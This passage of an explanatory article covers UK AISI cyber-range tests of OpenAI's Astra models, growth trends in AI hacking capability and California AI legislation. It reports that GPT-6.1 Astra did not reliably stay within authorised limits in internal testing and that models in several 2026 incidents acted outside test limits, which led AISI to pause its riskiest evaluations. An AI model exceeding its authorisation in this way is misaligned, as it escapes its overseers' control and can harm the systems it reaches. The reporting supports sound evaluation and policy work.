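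The estimates rest on few models and on only those six long tasks, and for most tasks the institute asked experts to guess the time needed instead of measuring it. But leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups have found similar rates. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks models can complete, imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, which tested hacking with ten professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

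Exponential growth is smooth, so none of this conflicts with the mirage paper. The forecasts went wrong because the rate changed, and the institute kept raising them through 2026 without catching up, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a report from the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro. The tests were also becoming too easy. Without a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models now succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon or use the tests to anticipate the next improvement.

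### The test that was supposed to last

After April the institute built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no planted route in, which The Last Ones had. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

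AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on the cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

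The mirage paper gives reason to distrust a jump from no successes to nothing but successes, and other tests do make the change look less abrupt. Irregular, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same set of hacking challenges. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that success rose from 14 to 63 percent on Easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on Medium and from 17 to 39 percent on Hard, and that neither model solved any Elite ones. The older model could already do some of this work. But it did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels are a doubtful guide to how far a model is from the next level.

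The Zero Energy result also needs qualifying, because the test was easier than a real attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), nobody was responding to intrusions, the institute had turned off one of Windows' security features, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could, on their own, compromise some share of British company networks. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

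Haigh also gave the clearest estimate of how long such a warning lasts. Models that anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, so he expects open models with comparable hacking skills during 2027. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. Half a year is enough time to patch software and tighten access to administrator accounts, but not to pass most laws or replace the old systems that Haigh wants organisations to take offline.

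Attackers were already using AI. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

### What developers caught before release

Developers' own tests provide the best evidence for Ng's optimism. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". When it began releasing Astra in September, it restricted the model's hacking abilities.

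Later that month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI caught the problem and held the model back, as Ng would have hoped. But the problem was the model's behaviour, and evidence that abilities grow smoothly with size does little to show whether a model will stay within its limits.

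In these cases testing revealed the danger only shortly before release. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than a month after its announcement about the model. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. The public learned of the results on Zero Energy on 1 December, after that launch and almost three months after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks is enough time for a company to decide whether to release a model, but legislators who had waited for this evidence would have been starting work after the models were in use.

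In several incidents in 2026, companies also learned only afterwards that their models had acted outside the limits of a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after an incident of its own. It resumed most of its evaluations around the beginning of October. Ng's "plenty of time" depends on continued testing, but AISI had to stop some of its tests for a while because they had become dangerous to run.

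### What the laws required and what companies did anyway

SB 1047 would have been in its second year by 2026 if Newsom had signed it, and SB 53 was in force throughout the year. The comparison with OpenAI's conduct over its Astra models looks like this:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Required under a written safety protocol | Developers publish their safety frameworks and reports | Tested Astra before launch and announced a possible Critical rating |
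| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | No audit required | Gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before launch |
| Risky releases | Barred if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Left to the developer | Restricted GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

The warnings about the Astra models did not depend on SB 1047. OpenAI tested its models under its own framework and gave AISI access by agreement. Opponents of the bill who expected a leading developer to do this work without it were right about OpenAI. But nobody can say what OpenAI would have done with no law at all, because SB 53 already required it to publish its framework and the EU AI Act required it to evaluate its most capable models.

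SB 1047 would have extended the duty to every developer above its threshold. Voluntary testing is less complete. By December, AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models too. The bill would also have given a court some say over a release like Astra's, which OpenAI decided for itself. No court has had to rule on whether restricting the model's hacking abilities would have brought the risk down to a reasonable level.

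The bill would have done less to improve the quality of the warning. Developers would have written their own protocols, so a company could have complied by running tests that recorded only whether an attack succeeded. The counts of completed steps came from a government institute with its own specialists and simulated networks, and California's bill would not have created anything comparable. Its incident-reporting rule would not have helped when companies discovered incidents late, because the 72-hour deadline began when the developer learned of the incident.

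Annual audits, which the Illinois law also relies on, are too infrequent for this pace. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold between audits. An audit in January 2026 would have found no model able to finish The Last Ones, and by the next January models would have finished both it and Zero Energy. Testing each new model before its release, and again when the developer substantially improves it, would catch more. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview within about a month of each other, which is a reason to include the retesting.
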